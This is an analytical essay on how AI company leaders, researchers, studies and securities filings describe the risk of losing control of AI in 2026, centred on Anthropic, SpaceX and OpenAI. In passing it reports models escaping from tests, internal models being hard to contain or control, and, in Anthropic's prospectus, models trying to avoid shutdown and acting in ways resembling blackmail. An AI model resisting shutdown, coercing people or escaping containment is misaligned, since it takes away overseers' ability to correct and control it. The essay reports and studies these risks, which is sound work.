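Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, accused AI leaders of warning the public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while boasting to prospective investors that it was their "competitive advantage". The prospectus gave those investors the warning too, though it may well also contain the boast. On Alphabet's October earnings call, Pichai told investors only that self-improvement would speed up Google's work.

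### What changed before the sale

In the October version of its prospectus, Anthropic said it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed one week later, gave a more specific warning. Anthropic now said that estimates and expectations for future models indicated that "we may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The policy is Anthropic's own set of safety rules, and reaching that threshold triggers extra precautions.

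In another amended filing, on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the definition, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The closest thing to a likelihood in any of these passages is "may imminently", which refers to the speed of progress, not the chance of a catastrophe.

According to Rijo, the first amendment to a prospectus usually either responds to comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and this one updated the accounts. So Anthropic probably added the new warning on its own initiative. Section 11 also gave it a legal reason to keep the text current until the sale. Musk has no duty to revise the 20% figure he gave on Rogan's podcast, which is still available.

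Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that the SEC had declared the registration effective and that the shares would cost $83 each. According to a notice on the prospectus cover, the SEC hasn't judged the document accurate or adequate, and claiming otherwise is a crime, so the declaration doesn't mean the SEC agreed with the warnings.

The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News. The warnings didn't scare off enough buyers to stop the sale. Investors may have read them as standard legal caution, or already known about them from Amodei's interviews. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a company loses little by telling the truth in public if investors barely react to bad news. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the warnings, though, and investors also had to consider revenue of nearly $17 billion for the latest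 quarter.

### SpaceX's filing and Musk's warnings

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated May 20, 2026. About three months earlier, Musk told Patel that he doubted humans would stay in control of much smarter AI, and he repeated this doubt to The Economist two months after the filing. The filing and his warnings are close enough in time to compare.

SpaceX warns investors that the Grok modes it designed to be less reserved, such as "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice, carry heightened risks. This warning about too few restraints is almost the opposite of the one Musk gives in interviews, where he says that AI could go insane if developers make it "politically correct".

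Mills wrote in October that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in an IPO filing. If Mills is right, SpaceX's filing five months earlier had no comparable warning about humanity, although Musk had told Rogan there was a 20% chance of annihilation. The same disclosure rules applied to both companies, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley worked on both share sales. The rules therefore give companies a lot of discretion over whether to mention extinction in a prospectus.

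A chief executive's bluntness in interviews also seems to be a poor guide to how blunt the company's prospectus will be. Musk has made starker statements about loss of control than Amodei has, but Anthropic's prospectus is starker than SpaceX's. This may be partly because SpaceX's 38 pages of risk factors also had to cover rockets and satellites. It would also be awkward for SpaceX to tell investors that the future it was planning would probably end with humans no longer in charge.

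The cover of SpaceX's filing says that Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, though a separate trust can choose a majority of the directors. Investors in both companies therefore know much more about who will control the company than about whether anyone will control the AI.

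### OpenAI's confidential draft

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't check whether it tells investors what Altman tells interviewers. The company said in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential S-1 but hadn't decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September it ruled out a listing that year (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*).

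The National described OpenAI as prioritizing safety, but the company may also have had other reasons to postpone its share sale. In June, three months before it ruled out the sale, it was already weighing the advantages of staying private, which include not having to publish the risks it knows about. Postponing a sale can be expensive, so it could otherwise be better evidence of concern than another speech.

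### When frank remarks become a risk factor

Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing lists Amodei's reputation as one of the company's risks. His podcast remarks can therefore affect what it has to tell its shareholders.

Anthropic has already had an expensive public dispute with the government. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends,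 and that customers may delay purchases.

Employees' remarks can also threaten a share offering. After Coxon resigned, the investor David Sacks said the offering "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Lawyers preparing a prospectus might want employees to make fewer such claims even if they don't believe them.

Warnings in the prospectus can also cause trouble for the company. Anthropic included them partly to protect itself from shareholder lawsuits, but after the filing became public, Senator Elizabeth Warren used them to argue for closer regulation. She wrote to Amodei that the risks needed "greater scrutiny" before public markets became entangled with them.

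## Systematic counts of what companies and executives say about AI risk

Senator Warren could quote Anthropic's warnings back to Amodei because the company had published them. But *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies had not publicly acknowledged any risk from AI, not even bias or fraud.

### How *Unmitigated?* found and coded statements

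The researchers, most of them at MIT, sampled the 1,000 largest companies by market value in December 2025. They took all of the top 100 and a random 100 of the other 900, so each randomly drawn company represents nine. They estimate that 62% of the 1,000 acknowledged no AI risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Of the largest 100, 32 acknowledged none. The published estimate implies that about 65 of the random 100 also acknowledged none, since 32 + 9 × 65 = 617.

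They collected 539 documents, including sustainability reports, AI principles, governance policies and an annual report from every company. They also emailed the companies to ask which documents were missing. Of the 173 emails that arrived, 16 got a response. A search for 165 terms produced 7,085 passages. An AI model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each passage acknowledged a risk and, if so, which of the 24 risks in MIT's AI risk catalog it was. A person reviewed the result for every company and every risk.

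On a test sample of 500 passages, the model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two people.

Identifying the particular risk was harder. Agreement here is the number of labels two coders shared, divided by the number either used. If one coder marks a passage as both "misalignment" and "discrimination" and the other marks only "discrimination", they score 0.5. Pairs of coders averaged between 0.48 and 0.64, so they often disagreed about which risk a passage described. This matters little for a common risk like discrimination, but misalignment came up so rarely that one changed judgment could halve its count.

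### What AI developers acknowledged

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

The size of the danger doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a companion survey, 272 experts put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030, if nobody took further AI-specific precautions, at about 39% for both discrimination and misalignment. Companies may have more experience dealing with discrimination, which was illegal in many places long before chatbots existed.

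The two companies were Alphabet and IBM, and neither said much. Alphabet wrote in a 2024 safety framework that protecting against systems "acting adversarially against humans may require additional Framework components". IBM included scheming in a list of "misaligned actions" in a guide to AI agents, but the list also includes people using an agent for something it wasn't built to do, which is closer to misuse. Neither passage gives a likelihood or comes from an annual report.

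The catalog also spreads loss of control across several categories. A model that copies itself would fall under "dangerous capabilities", which four of the thirteen developers acknowledged. People handing too many decisions to AI would fall under "loss of human agency", which two acknowledged. Some companies appear in more than one category, so at most six of the thirteen acknowledged a risk close to loss of control.

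These counts cover only official documents, so the researchers left out executives' interviews and speeches unless the company had published them as its official position. Microsoft is therefore counted among the eleven developers that didn't acknowledge misalignment, even though Nadella told CBS in 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem". OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are missing because none of them had listed shares in December 2025. A sample drawn today would almost certainly include Anthropic and SpaceX, and Anthropic's prospectus alone would raise the misalignment count by half.

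### AI risk in annual reports

Other researchers have counted AI risks in annual reports, which companies must publish whether or not they want to discuss AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 SEC filings of this kind from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies mostly mentioned legal and competitive risks, and many of the disclosures were generic.

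The two studies counted different things, though that 43% is close to the 38% of large companies that acknowledged a risk in *Unmitigated?*. For example, a retailer that warns investors it could lose customers to rivals with better AI has disclosed a competitive risk but hasn't acknowledged any of MIT's 24 risks, which are mostly about harm to people and society.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) covers listed companies in Britain from 2020 to 2025 and also reports a rapid rise in how much they write about AI risk. It used a language model to sort passages in two stages, and the researchers checked the results against 474 passages that people had labeled in 30 reports. The model found most of the relevant passages, but its labels matched people's only moderately well. That is accurate enough to show the overall rise but less useful for a rare subject like loss of control, where a few wrong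 labels could create or hide a trend.

Word searches can also count irrelevant statements and miss relevant ones. In May 2023, according to Lovely, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an "existential risk", meaning that it could hurt or kill a very large number of people. He has mostly warned about people misusing AI, so a search for "existential risk" would wrongly count him as warning about loss of control. The same search would miss Pichai's October 2026 remarks to investors about self-improving AI, because he used none of the usual words for danger.

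*Unmitigated?* is less prone to this problem than a pure word count, because its search terms included "AI" and a model then read the surrounding text. But a coder still has to decide what a euphemism means. For example, Anthropic's warning that its systems may "fail to follow instructions" could count as misalignment or as ordinary unreliability.

### The Future of Life Institute's ratings of leaders

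The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considers what leaders say in interviews. One of its 37 indicators covers whether a company and its leaders publicly recognize that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how often, specifically and prominently they say so. Blog posts, testimony and signed statements also count, but safety frameworks are excluded because other indicators cover them. Alphabet's sentence about adversarial systems, which put it among the two companies in *Unmitigated?*, would therefore not count toward this indicator.

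The table summarizes the institute's verdicts in July 2025 and July 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced an edition between those two.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Leaders warn regularly and proactively | Warnings are sharper, but safety commitments are weaker |
| OpenAI | Leaders sometimes discuss extreme risks | Same, with Altman slightly more optimistic over time |
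| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders discuss them regularly in interviews; Google's don't | Same |
| Meta | Leaders rarely discuss them | More emphasis since a change of leadership in 2025 |
| xAI | Musk warns; the company doesn't | Same |
| DeepSeek | Neither company nor leaders discuss them | Researchers and policy staff engage a little more |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Leaders discuss them; the company doesn't | Leaders are more active |
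| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | Rarely discussed |
| Mistral | Not covered | Leaders dismiss them |

Outside reviewers give each company a single grade for information sharing, not a score for each verdict. The grade covers this indicator and nine others, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each one. In 2026 Anthropic got a B+, partly for things like publishing the instructions it gives its models. xAI got a D, although Musk has made some of the starkest statements of any leader. The grades are therefore a poor measure of how openly leaders talk about losing control.

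The evidence behind the verdicts also has errors and gaps. The 2026 edition cites Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for a 25% chance of catastrophe, but the figure isn't in the essay. Amodei gave it in answer to an interviewer's question on stage at an Axios conference four months earlier. A reader of the index would wrongly think that he offers such odds in writing without being asked.

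The institute also cites Pichai's interview with Lex Fridman, but only for his enthusiasm about AI that improves itself. It leaves out his remark in the same interview that the underlying risk was "pretty high". That remark alone wouldn't change the conclusion that Google's leaders don't regularly discuss extreme risks, but the reviewers should have seen it.

More seriously, the indicator rewards leaders for agreeing that AI could be catastrophic. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, says warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". He may well be wrong, but his position is clear and public. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on these risks, and its evidence for Z.ai includes the chief executive's signature on a statement the institute organized.

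The institute reports that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. That finding compares leaders' statements with their companies' actions, not with their statements to other audiences. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, instead complains on the Future of Life Institute's website that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

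The index and *Unmitigated?* can also give different impressions of the same company. *Unmitigated?* found no acknowledgement of misalignment by Meta in documents it collected mostly in early 2026. The index, which includes evidence up to June, credits Meta with "loss-of-control provisions". Meta may have published these provisions after the documents were collected, or the researchers may have interpreted the same text differently.

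### Lovely's collection of quotations

Lovely's compilation of executives' statements is much less systematic than the larger studies, but unlike them, it often includes the question the executive was answering. Nadella's remark about runaway AI, for example, would look like an unprompted warning without the CBS interviewer's question about "lights out for humanity".

Lovely had no rule for choosing quotations. He concentrated on large technology companies because he thought reporters had neglected their leaders' views, and he invited readers to send him anything he had missed. This favors memorable remarks, because readers are unlikely to send in an interview in which an executive didn't mention extinction. The collection can therefore show that a leader said something but not how often.

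It also contains no earnings calls or securities filings, and its latest entries are from December 2024, before Amodei went back to giving percentages.

The collection does include a few statements that one person made close together in time. In December 2024, Altman told the DealBook Summit that many of people's safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment", implying that they would come later, on the way to superintelligence. That same month, when Fox News asked him about AI taking over, he talked about people and companies with too much power. He sounded more willing to discuss the danger at DealBook. But Lovely doesn't give the DealBook question, so the difference could come from the question, the audience or chance.

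### How to compare the same leader across settings

None of these works systematically follows individual leaders from one setting to another, so they cannot separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the speaker. *Unmitigated?* and the studies of annual reports count companies, while the Future of Life Institute combines interviews, testimony and speeches into one verdict.

The researchers would start with a list of every public appearance by a fixed group of leaders over, say, two years, including those in which nobody mentioned risk. They would then pair appearances by the same leader in different settings within the same month. Musk provides one pair. According to the Future of Life Institute, he told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all", and SpaceX's prospectus is dated about three weeks later. Musk's lawyers and colleagues helped write the prospectus,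 though, so the researchers would have to analyze filings separately from speech.

Researchers would also need full transcripts, because summaries often change what a leader said. For earnings calls, they should code the prepared remarks separately from the answers to questions, so they can compare the two with the same speaker, audience and date.

At least two people would code each passage on the four questions, without knowing who said it or where. An assistant would first remove names, dates and phrases that reveal the speaker or setting, such as "Senator" or "our next question comes from". This won't always work, because the content itself can identify the speaker. An answer that discusses both AI and Mars, for example, would suggest Musk. The coders should therefore also guess the setting, so that readers can see how well the blinding worked.

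The study wouldn't need to be large. Suppose the coders pair each leader's interviews with the same leader's earnings calls, and find several pairs in which the leader described AI acting against human intentions in only one of the two. If the setting made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all *n* pairs going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 6% for five pairs and 3% for six, so six would be significant at the usual 5% level. But the pairs should come from several leaders, because six from Musk would mostly be evidence about him.

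The question an executive is asked is the hardest thing to match across settings. Researchers could grade each question by how directly it raises the subject, from no mention of risk, through AI risk in general and loss of control in particular, to a request for a probability, and then compare only answers to questions of the same grade. Podcasts and hearings may include enough comparable questions, but earnings calls may include almost none, because analysts seldom ask about loss of control. Statistical methods cannot supply the missing answers.

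SpaceX takes some shareholder questions on its calls, so a group of investors could submit the same plain question every quarter about losing control of AI. They could also send it to podcast hosts and legislative staff. Even if the company never read the question out, the researchers would know that someone had asked it.

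## One company's statements across settings, September to November 2026

Nobody has run that study, but Anthropic's statements in the autumn of 2026 supply some of the data for it. In the eleven weeks from September 8, its researchers, its chief executive, a representative at a hearing and the lawyers who worked on its prospectus all addressed the danger of people losing control of AI. The statements all come from one company, which had little time to change its position. But different people spoke in different settings, which matters a good deal when comparing the statements.

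### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On September 8, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on them, but did not call it fake.

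Coxon wrote in the post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, some leaders tailor their words to the audience, and their interviews understate what they believe. But he named nobody, and outsiders can't check what he heard.

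The next day, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Leaving meant giving up that equity, so his warning wasn't cheap talk in Farrell and Gibbons's sense. He still had equity in OpenAI, but his post accused OpenAI as well, so he had no obvious financial reason to write it. The sacrifice is good evidence that he believed his warning, but not that the warning was correct.

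He was milder in the interview than in the post. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the future because a company "under pressure to race" has to cut corners. Someone who had read only the post might well have assumed he had seen something worse. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Most of the podcast warnings came in response to an interviewer's question, whereas this interview led him to qualify his warning.

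### Hubinger's estimate

Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon on X that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% in the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads research there on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than they are), wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

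Hubinger's estimate is arguably more alarming than Amodei's 10 to 25%, even though it looks lower, because it covers only the death of every human being within the next ten years. Amodei's range covers many kinds of catastrophe, and he attached no date to it.

Hubinger published his estimate unprompted, in a reply to a colleague's post, about seven weeks before his employer's prospectus came out. Lawyers preparing a share sale would almost certainly not have chosen his wording, so vetting can't have had much effect on what he wrote.

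Coxon's post had 142 million views within about a day and a half, although Axios described him as a "low-level" employee. Amodei had been giving Axios reporters similar warnings for years without anything like this response. Members of Congress who rarely join debates about AI commented on the post, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Senator Ted Cruz, who usually talks about beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

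Coxon's low rank may have helped his post get attention. A chief executive who says AI could kill everyone and then returns to work may be suspected of advertising, but Coxon had quit his job. People in Washington were also still nervous about the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the same post a year earlier might have attracted much less notice.

Anthropic's official statements about that summer's incidents dealt with safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. That was a sensible response to models escaping from tests, but it doesn't address Hubinger's point that nobody has a plan for models far more capable than these.

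### Amodei's essay and interviews

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the leading companies should slow down together. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if researchers spent it on alignment (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

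Amodei's "something goes seriously wrong" is much vaguer than Hubinger's "AI could kill all humans", but Amodei also says in the same sentence what would lower the risk and roughly how long that would take. Unlike a researcher, a chief executive who wants other companies to slow down has to offer them a plan as well as a warning.

Anthropic had already called for a slowdown in June. In September Amodei also committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent access to its models, so that they could judge whether it was keeping its safety promises. He asked competitors to accept such evaluators too, in an interview previewed in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026). Permanent access is riskier for Anthropic than a call for restraint, because an outside evaluator may publish something embarrassing.

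In the interview, which aired on Sunday morning, Amodei said that the exponential progress of AI was a warning sign and that "we need to slow down". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. This was harsher than Coxon's accusation five days earlier that executives sounded calmer in public than in private, and it applied to the industry as a whole.

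Amodei also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". This may be a smaller concession than it sounds, because Coxon had made two kinds of claim. He had said that AI might kill everyone, which Amodei had said in other words for years, and that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, which Amodei presumably didn't accept. A listener could take the remark as agreement with either.

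Amodei's June essay is a useful baseline because he wrote it for the same website, with no interviewer. After discussing the danger of AI-assisted hacking, he wrote that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. The speaker and format were the same, so something else must explain the shift, and the summer's break-ins are the obvious candidate.

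### The other chief executives and the president

OpenAI's leaders had spoken first. On September 6, two days before Coxon's resignation, Sloan (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Pacing consensus* as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Around the same time, according to Axios, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control. So Altman hadn't simply adopted Amodei's view when the two seemed to agree that weekend.

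The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Three months earlier, Altman had reportedly urged Congress to reject mandatory approval of models before release. These positions are compatible, since a company can want rules without wanting a government agency to approve each product, but OpenAI's emphasis had changed considerably.

In July, Musk had suggested that rival companies review each other's models. Amodei was now asking for something similar, but with independent evaluators rather than competitors.

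Executives agreed less about legislation. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks on a bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was skeptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. Executives can agree on television that AI is dangerous and still lobby for different bills, which, unlike interviews, would bind them.

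President Trump rejected the calls for more oversight on September 14, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). If the warnings were a bid for regulation that would favor large companies, the bid had failed to win over the person whose support mattered most. The industry then signed a voluntary safety pact with him. By October 5 Altman was saying that the world should accept some "bad things" happening with AI, Fortune reported. He had argued much the same in Delhi in February, so this was probably his settled view rather than a retreat from his September statements.

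### Senator Moreno's letter

On October 5 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach". Moreno said he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning them "that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter quotes Coxon's post, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's remark to CNN, and cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Moreno thought this "panic-inducing commentary" failed to tell people how AI could defend them against the same threats, and he wanted Amodei to talk about national security.

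Moreno combined several statements. Amodei's 25% was more than a year old and referred to AI in general, not specifically to Claude or extinction. Hubinger gave the extinction estimate. Moreno treated them all as the company's message to investors, which fairly describes how they would reach a member of the public. A senator can still hold the chief executive responsible for what an employee posts in a personal capacity.

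Extinction would hit every company's shareholders alike, which partly answers his question. The harder question is whether the investment makes the catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argues that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer. That won't convince anyone who thinks Anthropic mostly speeds up the race, as Coxon seems to.

The New York City Council held its hearing on the same day that a senator criticized Anthropic's leader for saying too much about catastrophe. The council's speaker wanted more detail from the company and asked its representative, Logan Graham, to quantify the worst case. He gave no figure.

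Coxon, who testified there too, put the chance of losing control at more than even. He had given no odds in his resignation post.

### After the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26. Its sentence about existential risk leaves out Hubinger's 10% figure, although much of Congress had probably heard of that figure by then.

On November 5, the outside evaluator METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's requests for a slowdown. He had asked for all the leading companies to slow together, so Anthropic wasn't breaking a promise by speeding up alone. Still, the finding makes his September statements weaker evidence of what the company will do, even if he was sincere.

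Later that month, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026). It reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

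OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's reply is more informative because the company could easily have reassured the public by saying that nobody outside could use the dangerous models, but it did not.

The Axios report also gives some support to Coxon's claim about private fear. But the report is about staff in general, while Coxon was talking about executives and senior researchers who soften their language for the press.

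### The statements side by side

The table applies the four questions to twelve of these statements. Each row covers only the remark discussed here, not the whole interview or document. "Partly" in the last column means the speaker chose the words but was replying to someone, following up an earlier statement or filling in a section required by law.

| Date | Setting | Speaker | AI acting against human intentions? | Likelihood? | Own models? | Unprompted? |
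| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 8 | Resignation post on X | Coxon | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| September 8–9 | Reply on X | Hubinger | Yes | Over 10% in a decade | Partly | Partly |
| September 8–9 | Reply on X | Marks | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| September 9 | Axios interview, on racing | Coxon | No | No | Partly | No |
| September 12 | Essay | Amodei | Partly | No | No | Yes |
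| September 13 | CBS interview | Amodei | No | No | No | Partly |
| By October 5 | CNN interview | Amodei | No | No | No | No |
| October 5 | New York City Council | Graham, for Anthropic | No | No | No | No |
| October 5 | New York City Council | Coxon, as a former employee | Partly | Over 50% | No | Yes |
| October 26 | Prospectus, on humanity | Anthropic | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| October 26 | Prospectus, on shutdown and blackmail | Anthropic | Yes | Already seen in tests | Yes | Partly |
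| November 24 | Reply to Axios | Anthropic | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Only Hubinger and Coxon put odds on the danger, and both were speaking for themselves. No one speaking for Anthropic gave odds in any setting. The hearing is the best evidence that the setting wasn't the reason. Coxon, who no longer worked for Anthropic, and Graham both appeared there on the same day, and only Coxon gave odds. Their views probably differ, which could also explain the difference, but Coxon's testimony shows that a hearing doesn't prevent a witness from giving a probability.

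The setting seems to have mattered more for statements about Claude. Press accounts of the hearing quote Graham saying that "getting this wrong has real consequences", which could be about almost any technology. Three weeks later the company told investors that its models had tried to avoid shutdown and behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Both were official statements. The council had asked for a number, which Graham could decline to give with little legal risk, but investors could sue over an omission. Anthropic was therefore more specific with investors, even though the council was considering new laws on AI.

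### Rank, lawyers and the speed of events

Coxon and Marks together imply that senior people worry more but show it less in public. The September statements loosely fit this, because Hubinger wrote about the death of all humans, while Amodei, several levels above him, wrote about something going seriously wrong. But the difference in wording might come from the setting rather than from rank. Hubinger was answering a colleague on X in a few sentences, while Amodei was trying to persuade rival companies and governments to do something difficult.

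Amodei has not always been the milder speaker, either. He had given interviewers percentage estimates for years, including in June 2026, so although he may soften his language, he can't have been hiding the size of his estimate from people who follow the news.

It is harder to tell whether he said less once the filing was public. All three of his own remarks in the table come from before October 26, and the company's statements after that date come from the prospectus and a reply to reporters. We would expect this pattern if lawyers told him to be quiet, but also if he was busy presenting to investors in private meetings. The table includes only remarks that made the news, so it can't prove that he was silent.

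The legal explanation has another weakness. The quiet period began well before October, and Amodei published his essay and went on national television during it. Saying "We need to slow down" is unlikely to help sell shares, so lawyers would have had less reason to worry about that warning than about a boast. They might have worried more about a new figure for the risk.

Fast-moving events could also explain some of the differences. Amodei said that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, according to the title of a clip in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026). In November, Anthropic added to its prospectus that its own research was accelerating. By the time it replied to Axios on November 24, the company may have learned things about its unreleased models that it didn't know on September 8. The prospectus and the reply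 could therefore differ because of new test results, not because one was for investors and the other for the press.

The comparison of Graham and Coxon avoids this problem because they spoke on the same day, and the comparison of Hubinger and Amodei nearly avoids it too. Anthropic also continued to give no odds as the new information came out, even after its employees, its critics and a senator had all stated a number publicly.
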